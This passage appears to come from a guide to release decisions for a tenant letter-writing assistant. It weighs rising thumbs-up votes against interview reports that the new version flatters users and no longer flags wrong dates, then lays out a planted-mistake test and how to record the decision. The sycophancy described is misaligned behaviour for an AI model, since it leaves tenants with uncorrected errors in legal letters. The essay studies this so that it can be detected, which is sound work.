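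| Outcome measures | Results get worse by more than a limit set beforehand | Ignoring users who find the new version unpleasant |

A smaller drop in the thumbs-up rate doesn't stop anything until the company has explained it, because people sometimes rate an assistant as less helpful when it improves their work. The rule also treats praise and reports of problems in interviews differently, because three tenants who describe the same legal mistake give the company something to check, while fourteen delighted tenants can't show that the letters are legally correct.

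### When a few interviews justify a delay

The team doesn't have to believe that a warning is probably right. Let *q* be the chance that the fault is real, *s* the chance that a test would detect it, *L* the loss from releasing a faulty version, and *C* the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if:

q × s × L > C

Suppose a week's delay costs the tenants' company £5,000, and releasing a faulty version would cost £60,000 in refunds and repairs. If the test is sure to detect a fault, the company should wait whenever the chance of a fault is above 8%. If the test would detect it only half the time, the threshold rises to 17%. The company should also count what tenants lose, such as a deposit, even though it doesn't pay for those losses.

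Interviewees' complaints deserve more weight if they brought up the fault themselves, if it appears in their logs, and if the team can see how the update might have caused it. A company that has just started training on votes, for example, has good reason to take complaints about flattery seriously. It also matters whether users would report the fault after the release. Tenants who dislike a new font will say so within days, and the company can change it back, but the votes may never show that the assistant has stopped correcting them.

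### A release with conflicting evidence

Suppose the company tests a new version of the assistant and gets 3,000 votes on each version. The thumbs-up rate rises from 81% to 84%. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 5 percentage points. The company also interviews 14 tenants who have used both versions, and five say that the assistant no longer challenges their mistakes. One says that it used to point out wrong dates, but now it says "Great!" and writes the letter.

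Both findings can be true, and the missing corrections may be the reason for the extra thumbs up. But the complaints may have other explanations. The new version may correct people so gently that they don't notice, or the old one may have challenged things that were right. The interviewer may also have suggested the complaint to the tenants.

The team first reads the five interview transcripts to see whether the tenant or the interviewer mentioned mistakes first, then looks up the logs of those tenants' conversations with the assistant, which takes an afternoon in all. Suppose four of the five tenants raised the subject themselves, and in three of the logs the assistant used a wrong date in a letter without pointing it out. That is enough to delay the release, but the team can't conclude from three logs that the new version is worse than the old one.

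More votes wouldn't settle the question, because they would only measure more precisely how many people like the new version. More interviews would mostly add impressions. The team needs to turn the complaint into a claim that could prove false: "When a request contains a mistake, the new version points it out less often than the current one." The test then goes as follows:

1. Write 200 requests that each contain one mistake, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a date that contradicts the attached lease. Have a housing adviser confirm the mistakes.
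2. Write 100 requests without mistakes, to see how often each version objects needlessly.
3. Give all 300 to both versions, then remove the version names and shuffle the answers.
4. Have two people mark whether each answer clearly points out a mistake.
5. Set the limit before anyone sees the results. Here, the company holds the release if the 95% interval for the drop lies entirely above 10 percentage points, and goes ahead if it lies entirely below. If the interval includes 10, the team adds more requests.

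Suppose these are the results for the 200 requests with mistakes:

| | New version points it out | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version points it out | 120 | 44 | 164 |
| Current version misses it | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The share of mistakes that the assistant points out has dropped from 82% to 64%. Both versions answered the same requests, so the difference comes entirely from the 52 requests on which they disagreed:

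drop = (44 − 8) / 200 = 0.18

standard error = √(44 + 8 − (44 − 8)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.034

The 95% interval runs from about 11 to 25 points, all of it above the limit, so the company delays the release. The current version objected needlessly to six of the 100 correct requests and the new one to five, so the new version hasn't simply become more selective about when it objects. If tenants ask for 50,000 letters a week and one request in ten contains a mistake, the new version would fail to point out about 900 more mistakes a week than the current one.

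If the current version had instead caught ten mistakes that the new one missed, and the new one had caught eight that the current one missed, the drop would be one point, with an interval from a three-point improvement to a five-point drop. The company would then release the new version and might ask the five tenants whether they had overlooked its gentler corrections.

If the new version does mention mistakes but puts them somewhere less obvious, the company needs a trial with people to find out whether tenants notice them. It could randomly assign participants to one version or the other, have them write a letter from a case file that contains a mistake, and count the letters that still contain it. About 170 people per version would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of letters with the mistake. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which compares ordinary and more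 sycophantic chats with a control condition, measures people's confidence in the choice they were already leaning towards. The company could measure confidence too, since a tenant who is surer of a wrong date is less likely to check it.

Once the developers have fixed the fault, the team should retest with new requests, because the fix may work only on the old ones. It should then run the test before every release, comparing the score with the previous version's and also requiring a fixed minimum, such as 80% of mistakes pointed out. With the comparison alone, five updates that each lose four points could all pass, for a total loss of 20 points.

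### Writing down the decision

The company should write a page about the disagreement before the test results arrive, when nobody yet knows who is right. For this release, it might contain:

- **Decision:** release the new version on Monday, or hold it.
- **In favour:** the thumbs-up rate rose from 81% to 84%, with 3,000 votes for each version.
- **Against:** five of 14 tenants said it no longer challenges their mistakes. Nine didn't say this, and two of them were glad it had "stopped nitpicking".
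- **Test and limit:** 200 requests with planted mistakes; hold the release if the drop is clearly more than 10 points.
- **Dissent:** the product manager writes, "Tenants are adults and can check their own dates."
- **Who decides, and when:** the head of product, on Friday.
- **After the release:** an adviser checks 100 letters in the fourth week.

People who object to a release should write their own entries in the record, because a summary by the winning side tends to make the other side sound unreasonable. The team should add the outcome later, especially when the predicted problem didn't occur. After twenty releases, the company would know how often its testers' doubts had been right, and could adjust how long it is willing to delay a release because of them.

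### Too small, too slow, too convenient

Fourteen interviews are too few to estimate how many tenants share a complaint. Even if the 14 were a random sample, hearing the complaint from five of them would be compatible with anywhere from 13% to 65% of all tenants having it. But the complaint is probably not rare. If only 5% of tenants would make it, the chance of hearing it from five or more of the 14 would be about one in 2,000. This calculation assumes a random sample and an interviewer who doesn't prompt people, so the actual evidence is weaker.

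A more serious weakness is that some people would complain about any version. The company can allow for this by interviewing users from both groups in the A/B test, with an interviewer who doesn't know which version each person used. If four of 14 people with the current version also say it ignores their mistakes, the update probably didn't cause those complaints.

Interviews need not slow a release much, because they can happen during the A/B test. In the planted-mistake test, each of the two markers reads 600 answers, which takes ten hours at a minute per answer. Most of the other work is writing the requests, and much of that can be reused for the next release. If an update can't wait, for example because it closes a security hole, the company should release it and interview people afterwards.

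A harder objection to answer is that teams use interviews to support what they already want. A manager keen to release can quote the two tenants who were tired of nitpicking, and a designer who dislikes the new version can quote the other five. Teams can abuse numbers the same way by picking whichever figures went up. The release rule helps a little, because good interviews can't get a version approved and bad ones lead only to a test with a deadline. It also helps if someone outside the team codes the transcripts without knowing which version they concern, and if the report covers all 14 people. A manager could still choose a limit so loose that no version would fail, so the record should name the person who set the limit.
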